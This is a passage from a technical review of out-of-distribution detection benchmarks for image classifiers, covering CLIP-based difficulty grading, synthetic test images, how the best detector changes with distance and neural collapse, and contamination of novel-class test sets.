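| KNN | 6.64 | 46.5 | 0.654 | 0.787 |
| Maximum softmax | 5.59 | 39.1 | 0.680 | 0.795 |
| ASH | 5.56 | 38.9 | 0.723 | 0.837 |
| ODIN | 5.26 | 36.8 | 0.741 | 0.849 |
| DICE | 4.52 | 31.6 | 0.694 | 0.789 |
| MDS | 3.50 | 24.5 | 0.523 | 0.589 |
| GradNorm | 1.27 | 8.9 | 0.701 | 0.730 |
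| RankFeat | 0.79 | 5.5 | 0.573 | 0.590 |

The researchers report that most detectors gain nearly 40 points between the lowest and highest semantic levels. That describes the first four rows fairly well, though DICE and MDS gain less. CLIP graded the pictures without using ResNet-50's output, so this rise is not built into the method as it is in a severity curve. The rise is therefore evidence that most detectors do better as a picture's content moves away from the training classes.

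The cause of the low scores near the training classes is less clear. The researchers treat the gap in scores between all pictures and distant ones as a sign of labelling problems, because many nearby pictures show something from a training class. But the gap would also appear if every label were correct and similar classes were harder to detect, so the grid can't distinguish between these explanations.

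### What a flat curve means

GradNorm and RankFeat have nearly flat curves, so their scores depend little on the semantic distance that CLIP measures. The researchers suggest that these detectors use low-level features that CLIP does not extract.

RankFeat and GradNorm both have AUROCs that change little with distance. RankFeat's average is 0.573, so it barely separates these pictures from the training classes at any distance. GradNorm's average is 0.701, higher than that of KNN or the maximum softmax probability, so it must respond to some difference between the two collections that has little to do with semantic distance.

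The number of objects in a picture may partly explain that difference. According to the researchers, GradNorm tends to flag pictures when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over many classes. Many ImageNet-21K pictures contain several objects, which could produce such a spread whether or not the objects are familiar.

The semantic slope is a poor measure of a detector's quality by itself. The researchers consider a higher slope better, but a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 1 at every level and a slope of 0. A detector can also get a steep slope by failing on images close to the training classes. KNN has the steepest slope of the eight detectors but only the sixth-highest AUROC on all the images.

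KNN's slope may also benefit from KNN's similarity to the benchmark's grading method. KNN scores a picture by its distance to a near neighbour in ResNet-50's features, and the benchmark grades it the same way using CLIP's features. If the two networks arrange pictures similarly, KNN's score will follow the benchmark's levels especially closely.

### The effect of missing cells

Covariate shift had less effect in these tests. For seven of the eight detectors, the AUROC fell by at most 2.2 points per level as the style moved away from ImageNet-1K. The researchers conclude that semantic distance is the main influence on detection.

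The missing cells may make both effects look smaller than they are. Take an invented detector and a grid of two levels by two:

| | Low covariate shift | High covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Near in meaning | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Far in meaning | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Moving from near to far raises the AUROC by 0.20, and moving from low to high covariate shift lowers it by 0.10. If the cell for near images with high covariate shift is missing, as tends to happen in ImageNet-21K, the near average becomes 0.70 and the far average stays at 0.85, so the semantic effect shrinks to 0.15. Both covariate averages become 0.80, so the covariate effect disappears.

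Comparing only cells that exist at both levels would avoid this problem. In the example, the two far cells still show the drop of 0.10.

### Generated pictures

The researchers also made Synthetic Incremental Shift, a set of pictures with no missing cells. They generated the pictures with SDXL-Turbo, a text-to-image model, using prompts that combined ImageNet-21K labels with 51 styles, such as "stained glass", "film noir" and "papercut". Each of the 64 cells has 5,000 pictures, for a total of 320,000.

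On these pictures, the effect of style reverses for most detectors. The table gives signed slopes, so a positive number means the AUROC rises with distance.

| Detector | Covariate slope, ImageNet-21K | Covariate slope, generated | Semantic slope, generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDS | −1.98 | +2.91 | 2.71 |
| KNN | −2.18 | +1.71 | 3.30 |
| ASH | −1.73 | +0.75 | 3.52 |
| ODIN | −0.46 | +0.72 | 2.71 |
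| Maximum softmax | −1.95 | +0.23 | 2.33 |
| DICE | −1.29 | −0.13 | 2.96 |
| GradNorm | −0.56 | −0.72 | 2.85 |
| RankFeat | +0.83 | −1.03 | 0.91 |

The researchers attribute the reversal to the strength of the style change. ImageNet-21K looks much like ImageNet-1K, so its moderate style changes mainly make the object harder to recognise. A papercut picture looks so unusual that a detector may flag it for its style alone. MDS and KNN have the largest reversals, which fits this explanation. Both measure distance from the training features, and a strong style can increase that distance whatever the picture shows.

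The researchers graded each ImageNet-21K picture by its own features, but graded each generated picture by the text of its prompt, before the model had drawn it. A prompt for an obscure object may produce a picture of a common one. Distances between text and pictures also need not match distances between pictures, so level 5 in one set may not be equivalent to level 5 in the other.

Most detectors have lower semantic slopes on the generated pictures because they do better at the low semantic levels. The researchers suggest that image generators leave patterns that make their pictures recognisable regardless of content. This is the same problem as in older benchmarks whose novel pictures had obvious artefacts.

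GradNorm changes in the opposite direction, with its overall performance falling sharply and its semantic slope rising from 1.27 to 2.85. The researchers note that each prompt names one object, so a generated picture is likely to show only one and the classifier's probabilities are less evenly spread. If GradNorm did rely on pictures with many objects in ImageNet-21K, removing them would lower its AUROC and leave it more dependent on content, as happened here.

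### Who should judge difficulty

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* criticises severity levels for ignoring covariate shift and for relying on a model that has learned only the training classes. That model may be wrong about other classes, but the researchers assume that CLIP has seen all the kinds of data in the benchmark, and they call it a "referee" that can grade every picture fairly.

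Galil and colleagues had already replied to the second criticism in their own paper. They see difficulty as specific to each model, so they do not look for one objective standard. A severity score measures only the tested model's confidence, so computing it does not require deciding what a viceroy resembles. A model assigns some confidence to its label for any picture, whether or not it was trained on that class.

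The Places365 classifier, for example, labelled lighthouses "bank vault". Severity levels built from the classifier's own confidence could reveal this problem, but CLIP might place lighthouses far from bank vaults and so rate them as easy to detect.

The criticism is stronger when the question is whether similarity makes detection harder. Severity levels cannot be used to answer that, because their curves fall by construction. Even GradNorm's severity curve would fall, and its flat curve appeared only because something other than GradNorm graded the pictures.

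Later work by the same four researchers supports the view that difficulty depends on the model. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 networks on two sets of 100 classes. One set consisted of 100 dog breeds, and the other combined those breeds into a single "dog" class and added 99 classes of other things. They tested whether detectors could separate 26 new breeds from the 100 known ones.

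| Training labels | Maximum softmax | ODIN | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate breeds | 0.740 | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| One "dog" class and 99 others | 0.514 | 0.526 | 0.503 |

Both training sets include the same known breeds, so CLIP would put the new breeds at about the same distance from both sets. Yet detection is fairly good with one set of labels and close to chance with the other. A scale based only on distances between pictures cannot predict this difference, because those distances do not depend on how the training labels group the pictures.

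Long and colleagues explain the result with what they call the semantic difference space. For a simple linear classifier whose k classes have average features μ₁ to μₖ, this space contains every direction in which the averages differ:

S = span{μ₁ − μ₂, μ₂ − μ₃, …, μₖ₋₁ − μₖ}

Training shrinks the classifier's weights in all other directions towards zero. If the training classes differ only in shape, for example, the classifier learns to ignore colour, so it cannot detect a new class that differs only in colour. The proof assumes that each class forms a round, bell-shaped cluster of the same spread. The researchers extend the idea to other models under further assumptions, but describe the extension as conceptual, not a full account of deep networks.

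A second experiment shows that even the division into content and style depends on the task. The researchers used DomainNet, which labels each picture with an object and a style, such as "clipart" or "painting". A network trained to name objects detected new objects with an AUROC of 0.751, using the maximum softmax probability. A network trained to name styles scored 0.514 on the same task. Style separates the classes for the second network, so the covariate half of CLIP's features would probably predict difficulty better. But the Incremental Shift benchmark fixes the roles of the two halves in advance.

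### Grading with the tested network's features

Long and colleagues also propose measuring difficulty without CLIP. They keep the tested network's features fixed and train a linear classifier, or probe, to separate training-class pictures from half of the novel pictures in a test set. The probe's AUROC measures how well a linear rule can separate the two groups when trained on examples of both.

| Test set | Probe | Best of ten detectors |
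|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 0.968 | 0.772 |
| NINCO | 0.936 | 0.852 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.987 | 0.862 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.665 | 0.589 |

On SSB-Hard, ResNet-50's features contain much more useful information than the detectors use. SSB-Hard is easier than NINCO for the probe but harder for the detectors.

The probe separates ImageNet-C images from ordinary pictures almost perfectly, even though ImageNet-C contains only corrupted pictures of training classes. The probe therefore does not measure semantic distance, and part of its success on SSB-Hard may come from small differences in how the pictures look.

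### CLIP's blind spots

To grade classes fairly, CLIP's distances would have to be reliable for every kind of image, and some evidence suggests they are not. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, plotted CLIP's image features in two dimensions and found the Textures test set close to the ImageNet images. Their CLIP-based detector also had trouble telling the two apart. For ResNet-50, however, Textures is one of the easier sets, and Long and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.960 with KNN.

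A CLIP scale might therefore grade textures as near even if they are easy for the classifier under test to detect. This is uncertain because a two-dimensional plot distorts distances, and the half of CLIP's features that the benchmark uses may arrange textures differently.

CLIP may also be less precise at short distances. *COOkeD* (2025), which combines CLIP with a standard classifier, reports that CLIP is generally stronger on far novel classes, while a standard classifier can be strong on near ones. The benchmark avoids one likely cause, shared words in class names, because it compares ImageNet-21K pictures with other pictures. If CLIP's features still don't clearly distinguish a viceroy from a less similar butterfly, both will be placed at the same low level, and the grid will not show that one is harder to detect than the other.

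Even if CLIP has seen everything in the benchmark, full CLIP still gives the wrong label to 30% of ImageNet-1K's test pictures. It does much worse on specialised pictures. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that CLIP without extra training correctly labelled 7.6% of the pictures in a wildlife-camera dataset and 20.1% of those in a satellite dataset. A CLIP-based scale would need a separate check before anyone used it on such data.

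Prompt wording is another weak point. Lee and colleagues found that CLIP-based detection is robust to image noise but very sensitive to how prompts are phrased. The benchmark uses prompts both to learn its matrix and to grade the generated pictures, so different phrasing might move pictures to other levels. The researchers who built the benchmark list the imperfect match between CLIP's text and image features as a limitation and suggest trying newer vision-language models.

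### Testing detectors built on CLIP

Grading images with CLIP creates a further problem when the detector also uses CLIP. If a detector scored images by their distance to the nearest training images in the same semantic half, its score would be almost the same quantity as the benchmark's grade, so its AUROC would rise steadily with the semantic level by construction. Detectors that compare an image with class names would have a weaker version of this advantage. The published results avoid this problem because all eight detectors ran on ResNet-50.

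*Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) warns that CLIP may have already learned the test categories during training, so a CLIP-based detector may recognise a "novel" class instead of inferring that it is new. That makes the test too easy for the detector, but the same knowledge is an advantage when CLIP is used only to sort images by distance.

Distance between classes can also be measured with WordNet, which does not depend on CLIP. Noda and colleagues used it to divide ImageNet-1K into 500 known and 500 novel classes, splitting the classes under each parent term between the two sets. A Dalmatian, for example, is known and a Great Pyrenees is novel. The nine CLIP-based detectors they tested ranked differently on this split than on SSB-Hard and NINCO combined. On the combined sets, CLIPN-A, which adds prompts with a negative meaning, scored 0.825,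 and NegPrompt, which learns such prompts from examples, scored 0.769. On the new split, CLIPN-A scored 0.771 and NegPrompt scored 0.810.

Noda and colleagues also criticise an earlier benchmark of graded semantic and covariate shift for changing the style of only the novel pictures. The criticism applies to the Incremental Shift benchmark, where the pictures of training classes are all ordinary ImageNet-1K test pictures. A detector that flags every papercut picture does well on the generated set, but in practice it would also flag a papercut of a known dog breed.

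When Noda and colleagues added new styles and corruptions to the images of both the training classes and the new classes in their test, every detector's AUROC fell, by 3.7 to 7.3 points. The ranking of the detectors hardly changed, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 between the two versions of the test. Those detectors all use CLIP, so the result may not hold for MDS or KNN on ResNet-50, which were most affected by the style of the generated pictures.

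## Which detectors do best at near, middle and far distance

On the standard ResNet-50, KNN is the best of four common scores on far data and the worst on near data. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) tests whether such reversals follow a pattern across many networks. Its November 2026 revision compares 22 detectors at near, mid and far distance.

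The study measures distance with CLIP, as the Incremental Shift benchmark does, but it grades whole datasets instead of single pictures, so the grades are coarse. CIFAR-100 contains both leopards and oak trees, for example, but gets a single grade for its distance from CIFAR-10.

### Four distances between datasets

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compare the CLIP embeddings of the training pictures and the novel pictures in four ways:

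- The Fréchet distance treats each dataset as a bell-shaped cloud of points and compares the clouds' centres and spreads. In one dimension, its square is (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation.
- The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) compares how similar pictures are within each dataset with how similar they are across the two.
- The centroid distance runs from each novel picture to the closest average of a training class. The researchers average it over the novel pictures.
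- The text distance works in the same way, but uses the closest class name instead of the closest class average.

The study puts the four distances on a common scale and sorts the datasets into three groups with k-means, a method that places each item in the group whose average is closest to it. The table shows two of the distances for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Lower values mean a dataset is closer to the training classes.

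| Novel dataset | Contents | Fréchet | Centroid | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | objects | 0.16 | 0.81 | near |
| TinyImageNet | objects | 0.32 | 0.93 | near |
| iSUN | scenes | 0.49 | 0.84 | mid |
| LSUN, cropped | scenes | 0.51 | 0.82 | mid |
| LSUN, resized | scenes | 0.52 | 0.86 | mid |
| SVHN | house numbers | 0.70 | 0.86 | mid |
| Places365 | scenes | 0.64 | 1.15 | far |
| Textures | surfaces | 0.67 | 1.06 | far |

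Neither distance alone would produce these groups. House numbers have the largest Fréchet distance but only a moderate centroid distance, so they are in the mid group. The groups also depend on the training set. When networks are trained on TinyImageNet, the near sets are iSUN and LSUN, the mid sets are Places365 and Textures, and the only far set is house numbers.

These distances depend on how images look as well as what they show. LSUN scenes are in the mid group and Places365 scenes are in the far group, although both collections show rooms and buildings. The mid group also includes the resized LSUN pictures, whose obvious artefacts may cause some of the apparent effect of middle distance.

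### How stable the groups are

The order of the datasets by Fréchet distance, KID or centroid distance is similar across three versions of CLIP, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.83. The order by text distance is much less stable, with an average correlation of 0.58 and a minimum of −0.33, but leaving this distance out does not change any of the groups.

Another clustering method, Ward's, also gave the same groups for all 12 combinations of training set and CLIP version. A third method, average linkage, gave different groups for four of the 12.

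The choice of three groups has weaker support. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier based it on the silhouette score, which has a maximum of 1 and is high when items are much closer to their own group than to the next one. Three groups score 0.46, barely above the 0.45 for two. Using four or more always leaves at least one group with a single dataset, but with three groups, the far group for TinyImageNet already has only one. On ImageNet, the same rule gives two groups.

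### The leading detectors

The researchers mainly tested 280 copies of VGG-13, a convolutional network that scans the picture with small filters, and 40 ViTs. The VGG-13 copies were trained from scratch. The ViTs were first trained on ImageNet-1K and then fine-tuned, or trained further, on the study's own classes.

Each network was trained on one of four sets of classes: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, or SuperCIFAR-100, which is CIFAR-100 with 20 broader labels. The VGG-13 networks also differed in how they were trained to estimate uncertainty. ConfidNet trains a classifier normally and adds a small network that predicts its confidence. The DeVries method lets the classifier use hints about the right label, with a penalty for using them. Deep Gamblers adds an option to abstain.

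Two related measures, AURC and AUGRC, replace AUROC in this study. To compute AUGRC, suppose the detector accepts pictures one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest. At each point, one takes the share of all test pictures that are both novel and already accepted. AUGRC is the average of that share over the whole process, so lower is better. If a share π of the test pictures is novel, then, ignoring ties:

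AUGRC = π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC) + π²/2

For a given network and test set, π is fixed, so AUGRC and AUROC rank the detectors in the same order. This holds because the study compares novel pictures only with training-class pictures that the network labels correctly.

The study then uses ranks to identify the leading detectors. A Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ at all, and Conover's test compares the detectors in pairs. The leading group consists of the detector with the best rank and others that do not differ significantly from it or from each other. The pairwise tests do not correct for the large number of comparisons. A stricter test would keep every detector in the leading group and may add others, so a detector's absence from the group is weak evidence that it is worse.

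Several of the leading detectors are new here:

- energy, log Σ exp(zᵢ), is a smooth version of the maximum logit
- CTM is the largest cosine between a picture's features and the last-layer weights of any class, so it ignores the length of the features
- fDBD measures how far the features lie from the boundaries between the predicted class and the others, relative to their distance from the training average
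- NNGuide multiplies energy by a measure of similarity to nearby training pictures
- PCA error measures how much of the features is lost when one keeps only the main directions of the training features, and kernel PCA error is a non-linear version
- Residual is the size of the part outside those main directions, and ViM combines it with energy
- pNML measures how easily one could change the prediction by retraining the last layer on the picture

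Energy and the maximum logit are what Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier call margin-based scores. CTM, fDBD and NNGuide are geometry-aware.

| Distance | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Near | energy and maximum logit, often NNGuide | no consistent leader |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | kernel PCA error, for three of the four training sets |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, Residual, ViM |

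On VGG-13, the best detectors shift from scores based on the logits to scores based on the direction or position of the features as distance increases. The shift is gradual, since energy still leads at mid distance and NNGuide is in the leading group at both near and far distance. It also depends on the training set. With CIFAR-10, energy leads alone at mid distance and is still in the leading group at far distance.

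The ViTs do not show this change. Scores based on reconstruction or residuals are among their best detectors at every distance. Architecture may not be the only reason, because the ViTs, unlike VGG-13, also had the extra pretraining.

The pattern may not carry over to larger training sets either. A version of MDS that first scales all features to the same length rarely gives the best result on these small datasets, but on ImageNet it does so more often than any other detector, in 34% of cases.

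### What the middle group adds

When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier repeated the analysis with the usual near/far split, eight detectors tied for best on far data for a ViT trained on CIFAR-100. With three distance groups, kernel PCA error did best at mid distance, and Residual and ViM did best at far distance. The two-way result alone would have given a user little basis for choosing among the eight.

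For VGG-13 trained on CIFAR-10, the best detectors at both distances in the two-way split were energy, the maximum logit and NNGuide. In the three-way split, energy alone led at middle distance, and NeCo, another score based on the main directions of the features, joined the leaders at far distance.

The two-way and three-way versions differ in their datasets as well as their number of groups. The two-way version left out iSUN and both LSUN sets because the standard benchmark does not use them, so its far group was the original far group plus house numbers. The eight-way tie shows that adding one unlike dataset can blur a clear result, but the study did not test the same datasets split first into two groups and then into three.

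### Neural collapse

To explain why the leaders change, the researchers looked at how each network arranges its features. Late in training, many classifiers approach a simple arrangement called neural collapse. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, describe its four parts:

- the features of each class gather tightly around their mean
- the class means spread out evenly around a common centre
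- each class's last-layer weights point in the same direction as its mean
- the classifier in effect chooses the class with the nearest mean

With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/(C − 1). Three means are therefore 120° apart, and ten are about 96° apart. Real networks only approach this arrangement, often more closely on training pictures than on test pictures.

Suppose a network has three training classes, monarch, bagel and sea lion, and three feature dimensions. Measured from the centre, the class means are (1, 0, 0), (−0.5, 0.87, 0) and (−0.5, −0.87, 0). They all lie in one plane, so the network does not need the third dimension to tell them apart. Here are three invented test pictures:

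| Picture | Features | Distance to nearest mean | Largest cosine with a mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another monarch | (0.98, 0.10, 0.05) | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Viceroy | (0.95, 0.05, 0.10) | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| Truck | (0.10, 0.10, 0.80) | 1.21 | 0.12 |

The network learned to respond to orange wings with black veins, which the viceroy also has, so the viceroy's features are close to the monarch mean. A detector based on distance or direction cannot separate the two butterflies. The truck has few of the cues that distinguish the training classes, so most of its feature vector lies outside the plane and the detector flags it easily.

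The example also shows how feature length could change which detector does best. If the weights equal the class means, the maximum logit is 0.98 for the monarch picture and 0.10 for the truck. If the truck's features were ten times as long, its maximum logit would rise to 1.0, above the monarch's, while its cosine would stay at 0.12. CTM would still flag the truck, but the maximum logit would accept it.

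However, the length of the feature vector could help detect a class that is similar to a training class. If the viceroy's features were (0.70, 0.04, 0.07), their cosine with the monarch mean would still be 0.99, but the maximum logit would be only 0.70, so the maximum logit would detect a viceroy that CTM misses.

### Measurement and interpretation

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured how closely their networks approach neural collapse. One measure compares the last-layer weights with the class means. It is 0 when they line up perfectly and 2 when they are unrelated. It is between 0.03 and 0.13 for VGG-13, depending on the training set, and between 0.85 and 1.27 for the ViTs. These values correspond to overall cosines of about 0.94 to 0.98 for VGG-13 and 0.37 to 0.57 for the ViTs.

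*NECO* (Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues, 2023) provides some direct evidence about novel pictures. It found that the class means become closer to perpendicular to the mean of the novel data as training continues, which fits the truck example. But it used one mean for all the novel data, and that mean can be perpendicular to the monarch mean even if the data include some viceroys that lie right beside the monarch mean.

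One plausible interpretation is that similar classes land near a training class's mean. This fits well with the Galápagos fur seals in NINCO, nearly all of which got past a distance-based detector.

The explanation based on feature length is less certain. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier offer an exploratory argument that energy and the maximum logit lose their lead at far distance because some far pictures have unusually long features. But in describing PCA error, the same paper notes that training-class features typically lie farther from the centre than novel ones, in which case length would usually help the logit scores.

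Their explanations for single training sets also depend on how they measure the spread of each class. They divide the usual measure by the number of classes. They attribute CTM's weakness on CIFAR-100 partly to loose classes, but by their measure VGG-13 features are slightly tighter for CIFAR-100 (0.0079) than for CIFAR-10 (0.0081). Without the division, the values are 0.79 and 0.08, which would support their explanation.

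Researchers also disagree about whether collapse helps detection. *NECO* cites a 2023 study by Haas and colleagues as evidence that collapse can help, while *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites the same study as evidence that features close to collapse make novel pictures harder to separate.

### Choosing a detector from the collapse measures

If the arrangement of the features determines which detectors work, networks with similar collapse measures should have similar detector rankings. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier checked this with a Mantel test. They computed how much pairs of network configurations differed in eight collapse measures and how much they differed in detector rankings, then correlated the two sets of differences.

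| Networks | Correlation, all distances | Strongest at |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, ConfidNet | 0.63 | mid (0.67) |
| VGG-13, DeVries | 0.62 | far (0.70) |
| VGG-13, Deep Gamblers | 0.37 | far (0.50) |
| Fine-tuned ViT | 0.70 | mid (0.84) |

All four overall correlations are statistically significant, and remain so after controlling for how well the networks perform on their own training classes. Part of the link could still come from the training sets, because networks trained on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet differ in many ways. When the researchers also controlled for the training set, three of the four correlations remained significant. These correlations don't show that collapse causes the differences. A direct test would train networks to different degrees of collapse and check whether the best detectors change.

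The researchers also tried to choose detectors for new networks from the collapse measures alone. They fitted a simple statistical model for each detector on the VGG-13 results, then used these models to shortlist about eight of the 22 detectors for each of 56 ResNet-18 networks. The table shows how much worse the best shortlisted detector's AUGRC was, on average, than the best AUGRC among all 22.

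| Choice | Near | Mid | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist from collapse measures | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Random shortlist of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| CTM every time | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |

The shortlist is a real improvement over a random shortlist, reducing the loss by 36% at near and mid distance and by 65% at far distance. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier emphasise the comparison with CTM, the best single detector in this test, where the reduction is 55% to 80%. That comparison favours the shortlist because a shortlist is scored by its best member, which a user would not know in advance. Even a random shortlist beats CTM by this measure.

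The gain does not extend to fine-tuned ViTs or to 47 ImageNet models, where a random shortlist did about as well. The test also gives only limited support for changing detectors with distance, because each network gets one shortlist for all three distances. CTM was the best single choice on ResNet-18 even at near distance, where energy and the maximum logit had led on VGG-13.

### Fifty-six versions of one network

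The ResNet-50 study by Krumpl and colleagues separates the effect of training from that of architecture, using 56 networks and 21 detectors. Besides near and far images, it includes the extreme group (digits and clothing) and a synthetic group of patterns that imitate problems such as a faulty sensor.

Detection improves with accuracy and then declines slightly in each of the four groups, as it does overall, but by different amounts. Results vary least on the near group, where most detectors perform poorly however the network was trained. They vary most on the extreme and synthetic groups, so pictures that look nothing like the training data are not reliably easy to detect.

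The decline can be steep for some detectors. Three training methods raise accuracy: MixUp, which blends pictures; CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another; and a newer torchvision recipe, which combines both with other changes. The table gives their false positive rates on iNaturalist, one of the far sets, for the maximum logit and for ReAct, which cuts off unusually high activations.

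| Training | Accuracy | Maximum logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| Newer torchvision recipe | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

ReAct does better than the other detector on the first three networks but worse on the most accurate one. Krumpl and colleagues found that the newer methods compress the features and leave more activations near zero, which removes the high activations that ReAct relies on. Detectors based on distances or broader feature statistics, such as KNN and GRAM, were more stable.

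They also calculated how much of the variation in AUROC comes from each part of the experiment:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Test group | 34.2% |
| Combination of network and detector | 21.1% |
| Network | 9.7% |
| Detector | 7.1% |
| Combination of detector and test group | 5.3% |
| Combination of network and test group | 3.4% |
| Combination of all three | 8.7% |
| Unexplained | 10.6% |

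The test group affects how well detection works more than any other factor, but it has much less effect on which detector works best. Differences between detectors that change with the test group account for 5.3% of the variation, while those that change with the network account for 21.1%. Part of this gap may arise because the study has 56 networks and only four test groups.

Much of the 5.3% comes from the extreme group, the digits and clothing, and without it the share falls to 2.6%. Leaving out the near group raises the share for combinations of network and detector to about a third, because the near group's uniformly low scores partly hid the differences between combinations. So for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, knowing how the network was trained is probably more useful for choosing a detector than knowing how far the new classes are from the training classes.

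## Hard classes that may not be new: cleaned test sets

On most scales, detectors do worst on the novel classes closest to the training classes. Some of those low scores may come from mistakes in the test data. If a picture from a supposedly novel class shows a training-class object, a detector is right to accept it, but the AUROC counts this as an error.

### How training classes get into the test data

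Test sets built from ImageNet-21K usually rely on class labels, and some labels outside ImageNet-1K mean almost the same as a label inside it. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite "pickle", which overlaps with the training class "cucumber", and "organ pipe", which overlaps with "organ". Other labels name a subtype of a training class, such as "rainbow lorikeet" for "lorikeet".

A broader class can also contain a training class, as "frozen dessert" contains "ice cream". Removing every hypernym and hyponym of a training class excludes "frozen dessert", but WordNet leaves out many such relations. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, point out that WordNet does not list "herbivore" above "cattle". "Police dog" is neither above nor below "German shepherd" in WordNet, although most of its pictures show German shepherds.

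Even when the label is correct, a training-class object may appear elsewhere in the picture. A picture of a table knife may also show a plate, and a picture of the sky may show a plane. Filters on whole classes, including those used for severity levels, cannot remove such pictures.

A few pairs of new and training classes are nearly impossible to tell apart in a photograph. A viola looks like a violin unless the two are side by side, and nearly every picture labelled "aqualung" shows a scuba diver, a training class.

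To see how common these errors are, Bitterwolf and colleagues looked through 400 random pictures from each of the usual test sets. They left out unclear cases and counted the pictures that showed a training class:

| Test set | Pictures showing a training class |
|---|---|
| Places (50 scene classes) | 59.5% |
| Species (animals, plants and fungi) | 57.0% |
| SSB-Easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-Hard | 41.6% |
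| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% |

Vaze and colleagues used WordNet distance to build two levels, SSB-Easy from distant classes and SSB-Hard from close ones. The distant classes contain more errors, so contamination is not always concentrated in the classes closest to the training classes. One likely reason is that WordNet distance does not reflect what else is in a picture. A class can be far from a training class in meaning and still appear next to it in photographs.

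### How contamination bends a curve

Suppose a share c of a level's "novel" pictures really show training classes and score just like ordinary training-class pictures. The detector cannot separate those from the training classes, so their AUROC is 0.5. If the clean pictures have an AUROC of A, the averaging rule gives:

measured AUROC = (1 − c) × A + c × 0.5

With 20% contamination, a clean AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74.

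The effect on the shape of the curve depends on where the contamination is. Here is an invented curve with three levels, first with 20% contamination everywhere and then with contamination that rises towards the near end:

| Level | Clean AUROC | Measured, 20% everywhere | Measured, 2%, 5% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Middle | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Near | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
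| Drop from far to near | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Contamination that is equal at every difficulty level lowers the whole curve and flattens it, because it pulls scores towards 0.5 and so lowers high scores the most. If contamination rises with difficulty, the curve becomes steeper, and in this example that accounts for a quarter of the measured drop. Rising contamination is the more likely problem on a severity curve, because contaminated classes tend to end up in the hardest levels.

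Real contamination usually lowers AUROC less than the formula suggests. If the contaminated pictures in SSB-Easy scored like training-class pictures, no detector could reach an AUROC above 1 − 0.534/2 = 0.733 on that set, but Vaze and colleagues measured 0.787 with the maximum logit on a ResNet-50. Many of the contaminated pictures must therefore score lower than training-class pictures usually do, probably because the training-class objects in them are small, partly hidden or in the background.

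Bitterwolf and colleagues' results on the pictures behind the severity levels support the same conclusion. A ConvNeXt-B network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, scored by maximum softmax probability, accepted 46.5% of the full sample and 36.8% of the clean pictures as belonging to the training classes. Since 38.2% of the sample was contaminated, the network must have accepted roughly 60% of the contaminated pictures, compared with 95% of ordinary training-class pictures. Even so, the contaminated pictures make up about half of its apparent false positives.

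### Checking every picture: NINCO

NINCO stands for "No ImageNet Class Objects". Bitterwolf and colleagues chose candidate classes that looked both challenging and new, mostly from the Species collection, and checked each class against WordNet definitions, species records and Wikipedia. They then inspected every picture themselves instead of hiring labellers. Because 1,000 classes are hard to keep in mind, the screen also showed the five training classes that a vision transformer ranked as most likely.

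They removed a picture if any part of a training-class object was visible, if they were unsure, or if the novel object was missing, as in photographs of animal tracks. They also read the training labels broadly. One training label includes both the scientific name of the Bornean orangutan and the plain word "orangutan", so they did not count the Sumatran orangutan as novel.

The list of likely classes may have left a small bias, since a checker is more likely to notice an object that the network has already recognised. The researchers also picked the classes by hand to be hard, so NINCO's average doesn't estimate how well a detector would do on a random new class.

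To measure the effect of cleaning, one has to compare the same test set before and after. These are the false positive rates for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, with softmax and with MDS, the detector based on distance from the class averages:

| Test set | Softmax, full | Softmax, cleaned | MDS, full | MDS, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 39.9% | 58.3% | 32.0% |
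| Species | 66.2% | 40.7% | 49.5% | 16.3% |
| iNaturalist | 15.2% | 14.1% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

The two detectors score almost the same on the full Places sample, but MDS leads by eight points once the contaminated pictures are removed. On Species, more than 85% of the pictures that MDS was marked wrong for accepting contained a training-class object.

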